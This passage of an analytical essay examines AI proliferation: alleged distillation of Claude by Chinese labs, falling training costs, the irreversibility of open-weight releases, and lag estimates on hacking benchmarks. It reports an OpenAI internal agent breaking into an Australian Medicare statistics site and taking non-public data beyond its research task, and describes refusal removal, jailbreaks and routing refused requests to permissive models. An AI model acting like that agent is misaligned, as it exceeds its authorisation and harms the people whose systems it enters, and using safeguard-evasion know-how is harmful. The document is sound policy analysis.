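In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of obtaining 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced the exchanges to these developers through internet addresses, account data, patterns of use and reports from other companies. None of the three had replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude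 distillation* appeared.

DeepSeek's share was only about 1% of the total. Training on 150,000 carefully chosen answers could improve a model's reasoning, but it would not account for most of what a general model can do.

The argument intensified in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. According to Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5*, he also said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. China's embassy in Washington called the allegations "entirely unfounded".

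Moonshot denied that K3 was a distilled copy. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, credited changes to the model's design and a new training method, which he said got as much out of 20 trillion tokens of data as 40 trillion would normally give. Ball, who attacked the release, conceded that distillation could not explain K3's performance, 李 reports. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said evidence for the claim was lacking.

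One public clue is that K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers and found that it did so in a significant share of them. One would expect this of a model trained on Claude's outputs, but it could also happen if Moonshot trained K3 on web pages where other people had posted Claude's answers, so the clue doesn't settle whether Moonshot ran a deliberate campaign.

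In September three American security agencies issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the four companies did not immediately respond. According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), the agencies also accused DeepSeek of generating training data for its R1 model this way since late 2024, and said the company's claim to have used very little computing power was therefore false.

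China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to its own work. The commerce ministry also called them groundless, but added that distillation is a common, neutral technique that American companies use too (quoted in Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). This defence of the practice would matter only if some distillation had taken place.

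On 30 September OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot. It said it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, found related activity among more than 15,000 users, and linked a core group of them to Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). A later press report said Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their newest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that this claim rests largely on anonymous sources and that no independent party has published server logs, account records or training data to support it.

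Somebody quite likely collected answers from American models on a large scale, since several companies and agencies report it and any ambitious developer would be tempted to do it. It is harder to know how much those answers contributed to the Chinese models. An American company's records can show which accounts sent which prompts, but only the Chinese developer knows what it did with the answers.

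### What distillation can miss

A student model learns little about subjects on which its teacher refuses to help. This may explain an uneven result for K3. The British and American government AI institutes tested how far it could get towards a working exploit for each of 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. An exploit uses a flaw to make a system do something its owner did not allow. K3 scored 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models. It never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws.

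The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters had blocked the relevant answers, so a model trained on Claude's outputs would have seen few examples of advanced attacks. The institutes had switched off the American models' filters for the test. If this explanation is right, the filters on a closed model also slow the spread of its most dangerous abilities to other models. But K3 would probably show the same weakness if Moonshot had copied nothing and had just put little effort into K3's hacking ability, so the result is consistent with the allegation but adds little support to it.

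Some AI models have outperformed the models they were allegedly copied from. The White House said in April that models distilled without permission do not match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, responded with a private test of ten scenarios in which a model has to find and exploit a flaw without human help. The flaws were not public, so no model could have memorised them. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus both beat Claude Opus 4.6, the model GLM 5.1 was said to have copied. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still did better than GLM 5.1.

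Ten scenarios are a small sample, and Lebovic's comparison doesn't show whether GLM 5.1 was distilled. Even so, a teacher's level is not a reliable upper limit on what its students can do, because a student's developer may combine answers from several teachers, discard the wrong ones, or go on to train the student on problems where a computer can check the solution.

The developer of the teacher model is best placed to interfere with distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards reduced the amount of data harvested by around 90% to 99%, and that it often bans accounts within two hours of the start of a campaign. IBTimes UK reports that this pushed the Chinese developers towards OpenAI, and that they found its defences looser. Since April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have shared information about such attempts, which makes it harder for distillers to move from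 one company to another. The courts have played little part. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that neither American nor Chinese law has a clear definition of distillation that a company could sue under.

The dispute matters for premise 2. If Chinese developers depend on the outputs of American models, American companies could lengthen the lag by guarding those outputs better. But if Moonshot's gains came from its own research, as the company says, better guarding would change little, and independent research is the hardest route to block.

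### Independent reproduction

Capabilities become easier to reproduce because the cost of training a model to a given standard keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the effects with a simple two-step model in which money buys computing and computing produces performance. The paper defines performance as something directly measurable, such as a model's error on test data.

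Let *i* be the money a developer invests in computing for training, *b* the number of operations it buys and *p* the performance of the resulting model. Then

$$b = f_h(i), \qquad p = f_a(b), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = f_a(f_h(i)).$$

The function $f_h$ represents hardware and improves as chips deliver more operations per dollar. The function $f_a$ represents algorithms and improves as researchers get more performance from the same number of operations. Pilz and colleagues call the combination compute investment efficiency. As it rises, the same investment gives better performance every year.

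These improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money to reach over time, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys more performance over time, so developers that were already ahead can go further.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate how a capability spreads with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a threshold. At first, nobody can afford to train such a model. As efficiency improves, the large investor can train one, then the company, and eventually the individual, but by then the large investor has moved on to abilities the others lack. If Capability X is dangerous, this order is somewhat reassuring, because a small number of large companies encounter it first and could warn everyone else. However, they might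 miss it, since abilities can appear abruptly even when performance improves smoothly.

Smaller developers catch up with the leader where performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a better one is now of little practical use. In other fields a small lead may be worth a lot. In financial trading, a firm that is slightly faster than everyone else can take most of the profit. A leader may also keep its customers after losing its technical lead if they find it inconvenient to switch.

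### How fast the cost falls

Suppose a training run costs $100 million today. Each year, better algorithms cut the computing needed to a third, and hardware delivers 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, doubling about every two years. Together, this divides the cost of the run by 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 each year, to about $24 million after one year, $5.7 million after two and $1.35 million after three.

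Training costs fell at similar rates in past cases. Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of about 3.8 each year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall by a factor of about 3.2 each year. Kembery cites an estimate of a thousandfold fall in five years, or a factor of about 4 each year. At that rate, matching the best model of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car by 2029.

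Algorithmic progress is the uncertain part. One estimate for language models, which Kembery also cites, is that efficiency doubles every 8.4 months (95% interval 5.3 to 13 months), a gain of 2.7 times a year (1.9 to 4.8). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect slower progress in small models. Earlier work had put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000 times. Using small-scale experiments and published results, the paper accounts for a gain of less than 100 times, or about 1.5 times a year. It attributes most of the rest to improvements that help mainly in large training runs.

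The table applies these rates to the $100 million run, with the same progress in hardware throughout.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Cost after 2 years | Cost after 3 years | Time until it costs $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | $23 million | $11 million | 6.2 years |
| 1.9 times | $14 million | $5.3 million | 4.7 years |
| 2.7 times | $7.0 million | $1.9 million | 3.5 years |
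| 3 times | $5.7 million | $1.35 million | 3.2 years |
| 4.8 times | $2.2 million | $0.33 million | 2.4 years |

After three years, the highest estimate is more than 30 times the lowest. Even at the fastest rate in the table, the cost takes more than two years to fall from $100 million to $1 million, so falling costs alone do not put such a capability within reach of small groups in months.

They can put it within reach of a rich competitor that quickly. If the leader spends *A*, a follower spends *B*, and costs fall by a factor of *r* each year, the follower catches up after

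$$t = \frac{\ln(A/B)}{\ln r}$$

years. With *r* at 4.2, a follower with half the leader's budget needs about 6 months, one with a tenth needs 19 months, and one with a thousandth needs almost 5 years. But if the follower with half the budget publishes its weights, all the others have the capability after 6 months as well. The speed of spread therefore depends much more on the richest developer willing to publish than on what an ordinary group could afford to train.

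The formula leaves out things that could slow the follower. It assumes that all developers benefit equally from new algorithms, but leading developers have stopped publishing many of theirs. Pilz and colleagues say such advances now spread through leaks, parallel discoveries and employees who change jobs. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would need almost 7 years instead of 19 months if it learned of no new algorithms and gained only from better hardware. Followers may also lack good data, or engineers who can keep a very large training run going. Leaders also keep increasing their budgets, which raises *A*, so a capability that first appears in a $1 billion run takes longer to reach a $10 million developer than one that first appears in a $100 million run.

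No single company can block this route, but a government can restrict exports of advanced chips or monitor the largest computing clusters. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, says that export controls have left China with a large and growing shortage of computing power, and that Chinese developers have tried to compensate by smuggling chips and using hardware abroad. Such controls limit how much a follower can usefully spend on computing. They become less useful against any particular capability as its cost falls, because the smaller cluster it then requires is easier to buy and harder to notice.

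### Having a model is not the same as using it

One objection is that most people could do very little with a frontier model's weights. K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each. Holding them in memory takes at least 18 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each, before allowing for working space. K3 uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, which reduces the calculation needed, but all of them still have to be available. Huang says the model's size is why Moonshot does not offer to install it on customers' own systems.

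Users can rent the hardware instead. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, 18 chips would cost $54 an hour, or about $1,300 a day. A criminal gang or a small company could afford that, but a teenager probably could not. Other companies also run open-weight models as a service and charge by use, so a customer may need only an account. But a company that rents out chips or runs the model can ask who its customers are and cut them off, so both options restore some of the control that the developer gave up by publishing the model. How much control they restore depends on whether every provider checks its customers and cuts off those who misuse the service.

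Smaller models avoid the hardware problem more completely. Developers can store each weight less precisely, which shrinks the file but reduces the model's quality somewhat, or distil a large model into a small one. Lebovic found that a small Qwen model regularly beat Claude Opus 4.6 in some of his hacking scenarios. A compressed version of that model can run on a laptop. The previous generation of small Qwen models could not complete the test. He adds that the small model is not a general replacement for Opus, so a laptop owner might have one dangerous ability of a large model without its other abilities. Computing power also limits how many copies of a model an attacker can run at once, so a laptop cannot match the scale of a data centre.

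Attackers also need skill, which is harder to rent. They have to choose a target, connect the model to suitable tools, notice when it goes wrong and use the result. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint Security told Axios that many of the AI-generated exploits and malicious programs found in real use are not very good, and that attackers are not yet skilled enough with AI to achieve their ambitions. However, criminals already sell one another ready-made AI tools, so one skilled person can supply many unskilled ones, and more capable models need less guidance. Lack of skill is therefore likely to delay cyber attacks more than prevent them. It is a stronger barrier in biology, where some of the skill attackers lack is manual.

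## What is lost once a model is outside its developer's control

The third premise is that the spread of a dangerous capability cannot be undone. A developer that discovers a danger in a closed model can withdraw the model, strengthen its safeguards and keep monitoring its use. Once the weights are on other people's machines, the developer can do almost none of this.

### Recall

When a developer withdraws a closed model, every user loses it at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher who used Claude Sonnet 4 to plan experiments on bird flu and moved to another Claude model after Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. With a downloaded copy, the researcher could have kept using Sonnet 4.

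Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a warning from the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* that there is no way to "implement a wholesale rollback" of the copies. A downloaded model runs without any contact with its developer, so the developer can't shut it down. The developer can publish a safer version, but users don't have to switch to it.

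Taking a model off the site that hosts it stops casual users from finding it, and companies that worry about the law will probably stop building on it. If the site acts within an hour, it may prevent most of the downloads. But anyone who still has a copy can put the model back online. If 1,000 people have it, deleting 99% of the copies would be an extraordinary success and would still leave ten people who could do this.

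A recall would also have to cover altered versions. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since OpenAI published it. Their files differ from the original and may have other names, so a search for the original file would miss them.

Very large models such as Kimi K3 are a partial exception, because most of their users depend on rented chips or a hosted service. A government could order providers on its territory to block a model, but it could not stop a provider abroad or a group with its own data centre. The order would also be less effective once smaller models could do the same things.

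Nobody can correct a release afterwards, so any check has to come before it. Özcan and colleagues point out that the decision to release rests on each developer's judgement. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss to run extra safety tests, but within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

### Safeguards

Most of the safeguards on a closed model work because every request passes through the developer's computers.

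| Safeguard | Where it works | After the weights are out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer's service | Absent, unless the new operator adds its own |
| Monitoring | The developer's service | Absent |
| Account bans and regional blocks | The developer's service | Absent |
| Trained refusals | The weights | Present in every copy, but removable |
| Gaps in the model's knowledge | The weights | Present in every copy, and harder to reverse |

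People who hold a model's weights can remove its trained refusals, usually with little expertise or expense. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version with the refusals removed. Even if "every" is an exaggeration, people who can't alter a model themselves can often download one that somebody else has altered.

According to NIST (2026), the American government's standards institute, people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust those are. This limits the protection offered even by Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which NIST found potentially more robust against jailbreaks (prompts designed to talk a model out of its refusals) than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

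Other companies offer safeguards that an operator can add. The French developer Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against written rules. This could help a business that wants to block harmful answers from its chatbot, but someone who wants those answers will leave it off.

Some developers build little protection into the weights to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a comparison by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

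The apparent conflict between SaferAI's result and NIST's may arise because a model can firmly refuse blatantly harmful requests while treating a hacking exercise as ordinary work. Open weights explain only part of the contrast with Claude. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and it could have trained the model to refuse more. That would have protected against careless or casual users but made much less difference to determined ones, who could have removed the refusals.

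Safeguards can also be lost through distillation. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to student models, which are trained on its answers. It also reports from its own research that a student could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers contained little about those subjects, because it had learned to reason better in general. If so, a teacher model's filters limit its students' dangerous abilities less than Kimi K3's weak results on browser exploits might suggest. Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying distillation as dangerous, so independent tests would be valuable.

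### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer could also try to make a model that never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by removing certain biology texts from the training data.

The researchers used two filters. The first searched every document for terms that a language model had taken from 24,453 papers relevant to biological threats. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks and went straight into the training data. The second filter, a small model trained to recognise the relevant kind of biology, examined the rest. Running both filters took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the second filter and discarded every document that the first had flagged, about 8% of the main training data.

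O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used unfiltered data for one model and filtered data for the others. They then gave the models a multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The unfiltered model answered about half the questions correctly, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. The filtered models did much worse, but the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

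The more important test was whether someone could add the missing knowledge through further training. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge a model has already learned, typically fail within a few hundred training steps, each of which slightly adjusts the model's weights. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than a tenfold improvement over the suppression methods tested.

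This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive publication, but it has serious limits. The 300 million tokens were only about 0.05% of the amount used in the original training, so an attacker with a large budget could train the model on far more. The models were also small and much less capable than current ones. A larger model might use the general biology it still knows to work out some of what the filters removed. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second kind of safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences they tested held against attackers who combined methods.

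Filtering training data is the most promising durable safeguard, but it probably suits biology better than cyber, where models are already most capable of doing the work themselves. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specialised facts about particular organisms and techniques, found in a small and recognisable part of the scientific literature. A model trained without those facts can still be useful to almost everyone. Hacking skill is much harder to separate from ordinary programming. A model that can find and repair mistakes in software already has most of what it needs to exploit them, and removing that ability would ruin the model for programmers, who are among its main customers. A model can also regain hacking skill through practice, without the filtered texts.

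### Sight

A developer that runs its own model can see what people ask it to do. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. One began in May when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed experiments that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, and planned to do them at a military institute.

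Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and told other AI developers and government authorities what it had found. It does not claim that any of the scientists in the five cases intended harm.

The report also describes six cases involving conventional weapons. In one, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and then test-fired a rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the group was asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic notes that governments and United Nations panels have usually had to reconstruct such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. In this case, Anthropic could follow the programme through the questions the group asked Claude.

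Anthropic could see only the work that passed through Claude. The Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that worked offline, without Claude. A researcher in China who was writing software for attacks on air defences used Claude alongside another model, which ran on an internal network.

Anthropic did not see everything even on its own service. The platform for life scientists had hidden requests by sending them through an arrangement under which the provider keeps no record of their content. Its operator returned within days of the ban and changed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. These are also Anthropic's accounts of its own investigations, with names and places withheld, and the company competes with the developers of open models. But no company could compile a similar report on the private use of an open-weight model, because nobody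 receives the requests.

### Why few incidents prove little

A developer that keeps its model closed can count the misuse it catches. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking. No such count exists for models that people run on their own machines, so the small number of confirmed cases doesn't show that misuse of them is rare.

How much this silence proves depends on how likely a case is to come to light. Suppose there are *m* serious cases of misuse in a year, and each has an independent probability *d* that someone discovers it and connects it to an AI model. The probability that nobody reports any case is

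$$P(\text{no reports}) = (1-d)^m.$$

The last column of the table compares a world with one case a year to a world with 50. It gives the probability that someone who initially thought the two equally likely should assign to the first after a year without reports.

| Chance that a case comes to light | No reports, if there is 1 case | No reports, if there are 50 cases | Probability of the 1-case world |
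| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 20% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.5% | 99% |
| 1% | 99% | 61% | 62% |

A year with no reported misuse is excellent evidence that misuse is rare if one case in ten comes to light, but hardly any evidence if only one in a hundred does. Nobody knows what share of cases comes to light for open-weight models, but all else being equal it must be lower than for closed models, because one of the main ways of discovering misuse, monitoring by the developer, is missing.

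The figure also depends on the kind of harm. People would notice an attack that killed thousands, so the absence of reports is strong evidence that none has happened. It is much weaker evidence that there has been no espionage, theft or failed preparation for an attack, because the people responsible try to hide these. Even after a visible attack, investigators may never learn that a model helped.

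A model still leaves some traces once it is outside its developer's control. Hosting sites count downloads, and CBS News found that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a common name for models without refusals. These listings show that such models are easy to obtain, but not what people do with them. Many users may simply find refusals annoying, and one download can supply a whole organisation. Criminal forums can show what people are selling and asking for, although sellers exaggerate and careful users keep quiet. Reports from victims are better evidence of actual harm, but they come only after the harm is done, and a finished piece of malicious software may contain no sign of which model wrote it.

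### The Medicare breach

Detection can be slow even when a developer has full records. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had been assigned to research medical spending. Before the break-in, it had tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian agency.

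OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first dealt with it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

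The damage appears to have been limited. The site held aggregate figures rather than individual medical histories, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it had handled its response.

The Australian government's own systems failed to detect the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to establish why, Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*. The government found out only because OpenAI had kept records of its agents' work, searched them, and eventually emailed the government. If a stranger had run the same agent on private hardware, the government would have had to rely on its own systems, which had missed the intrusion.

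### How far the objections go

Supporters of open weights, including more than 70 companies in their July letter, argue that publishing a model helps outsiders find and fix its vulnerabilities. SaferAI's comparison supports part of this argument, since its researchers could test GLM-5.2 fully while Claude's refusals stopped them from finishing.

Fixing the faults is harder. Mindgard spent a week prompting Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, until it bypassed its restrictions and produced dangerous information about weapons. Mindgard told CBS News that it had alerted Moonshot but received no reply. Even if Moonshot fixed the fault in its next model, people could keep using the copies they already had. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the companies' claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. Openness may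 let people learn sooner what a model can do, which is relevant to the fourth premise, but the developer still cannot reverse the release.

People also misuse closed models, as Anthropic's cases show. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Less is lost by releasing a model if attackers can already get past its safeguards. But the developer of a closed model can still block a jailbreak for all users once it learns of it. Anthropic's filters also kept the bird flu researcher on its weakest models, which the company thinks gave much less help than its best ones would have. The misuse and jailbreaks weaken the claim that closed models are safe, but they don't affect the claim that an open release is irreversible.

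Released models become outdated, which weakens the premise. Copies last indefinitely, but they may become less dangerous. In computer security, a model's usefulness to an attacker depends on which flaws defenders have already fixed. If defenders use a stronger model to find and fix every flaw that an older one can find, the older one becomes nearly harmless to anyone who has installed the fixes, although owners of old equipment that nobody updates would stay exposed. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sees early access to the best closed models as a chance to act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

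The objection is much weaker in biology. An old model that could help someone make a known pathogen would be just as useful for that after a better model appeared, and people would be no more immune to the pathogen. Only physical measures such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air or tighter control of materials would make the old model less dangerous, and these take far longer to put in place than a software update.

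## How long open models take to catch up

Several research groups have measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Nearly all their recent estimates are between three and ten months, which supports the second premise. But defenders could do much more in ten months than in three, so it matters how the groups made these estimates and why the estimates differ.

### Measuring a lag

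Researchers usually measure the lag by taking an open model's score on a test, finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and counting the time between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard tests into one score. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 had reached that level. By then, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had scored 60.

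A difference in scores can also be turned into a time, if one knows how fast closed models are improving:

$$\text{lag} \approx \frac{\text{score gap}}{\text{points gained per year}}.$$

If open models are 5 points behind on an index that rises by 15 points a year, the lag is a third of a year, or 4 months. This estimate assumes steady progress, so it is only rough when the leading models improve in jumps. The lag can also shrink without open models getting closer in ability. If closed models gained 30 points a year and open models stayed 5 points behind, the lag would fall to 2 months, but defenders with access to the best closed models would keep the same advantage.

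The result also depends on the day of the comparison. Suppose a new open model comes out every four months, and on its release day it matches the closed models of three months earlier. Just before its successor arrives, it is seven months behind. A researcher who compares models only on release days will report a lag of three months, and one who averages over every day will report five. Both are right about some capabilities, because the lag ranges from three months for an ability that the new open model only just reaches to almost seven for one that the previous open model narrowly missed.

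### General ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. In October 2025 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026 it estimated that the gap had averaged four months since the start of 2026.

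For the later estimate, Epoch identified the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It then found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

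This is a lenient rule. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap so much that the models can count as equal under a rule like this. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The score gap also suggests a longer lag than four months. It averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At 15 points a year, an 8-point gap would be a lag of 6.4 months. Epoch compares it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

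Other general comparisons give similar or longer lags. CAISI, the AI testing centre within NIST, judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the June 2026 model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Epoch AI also tests how well models understand photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score on this test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open models about seven months behind, according to *Open-weight models*, Epoch's list of its research on the subject.

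These lags are for the largest open models, which most people can't run on their own machines. In August 2025 Epoch estimated that models that fit on a consumer graphics chip take a year or less to match the frontier. So if a capability follows the general pattern, organisations that can rent a rack of specialised chips get an uncontrolled version after roughly four to six months, and people with a good gaming computer get one some months later. Small models may take longer to match the frontier on long, complicated tasks than on the exam-like questions that make up many tests.

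### Hacking ability

The most detailed study of how far open models lag in a dangerous capability is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. The institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two candidates for the most cyber-capable open model at the time.

The first test consisted of 70 tasks that each required a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Only eight of the tasks were at the expert level, which calls for more than ten years' experience, so the comparison is weakest for the abilities that would worry defenders most.

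The second test used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with deliberate weaknesses. In the range called "The Last Ones", a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when Anthropic released it.

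AISI estimates that, overall, open models lag by four to seven months. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. An attacker could run the DeepSeek model on the range about 71 times for the price of one Opus run, though the extra runs would help little if the model always got stuck at the same step.

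AISI is more confident in the results from the narrow tasks than in those from the ranges, because it used fewer ranges and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The ranges also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Their absence makes both kinds of model look more dangerous than they would be against a well-protected company, but has no obvious effect on the lag between them.

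CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which gives a lag of four months. It used a statistical method to combine the results of several tests, estimating task difficulty and model ability together. On its scale, a 400-point rise multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a 10% chance of success would become about 53%. The agreement with AISI is useful because the two institutes used largely different tasks.

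In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3, the model that failed to produce a full exploit for any of 41 browser flaws. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 did better on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven.

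The institutes did not convert these results into months, but the exploit test scores suggest that K3 was at least three months behind at building exploits. K3 scored 32%, below the 41% that GPT-5.5 scored in CAISI's earlier evaluation. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, and Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July. The two evaluations were not identical, but GLM-5.2's score differed by only about three points between them. The institutes' overall rating for K3 is uncertain because it rests on the exploit test alone.

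Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August 2026, and estimates of its lag differ. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses Epoch's separate index of hacking ability, puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models.

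| Evaluator | What it compared | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
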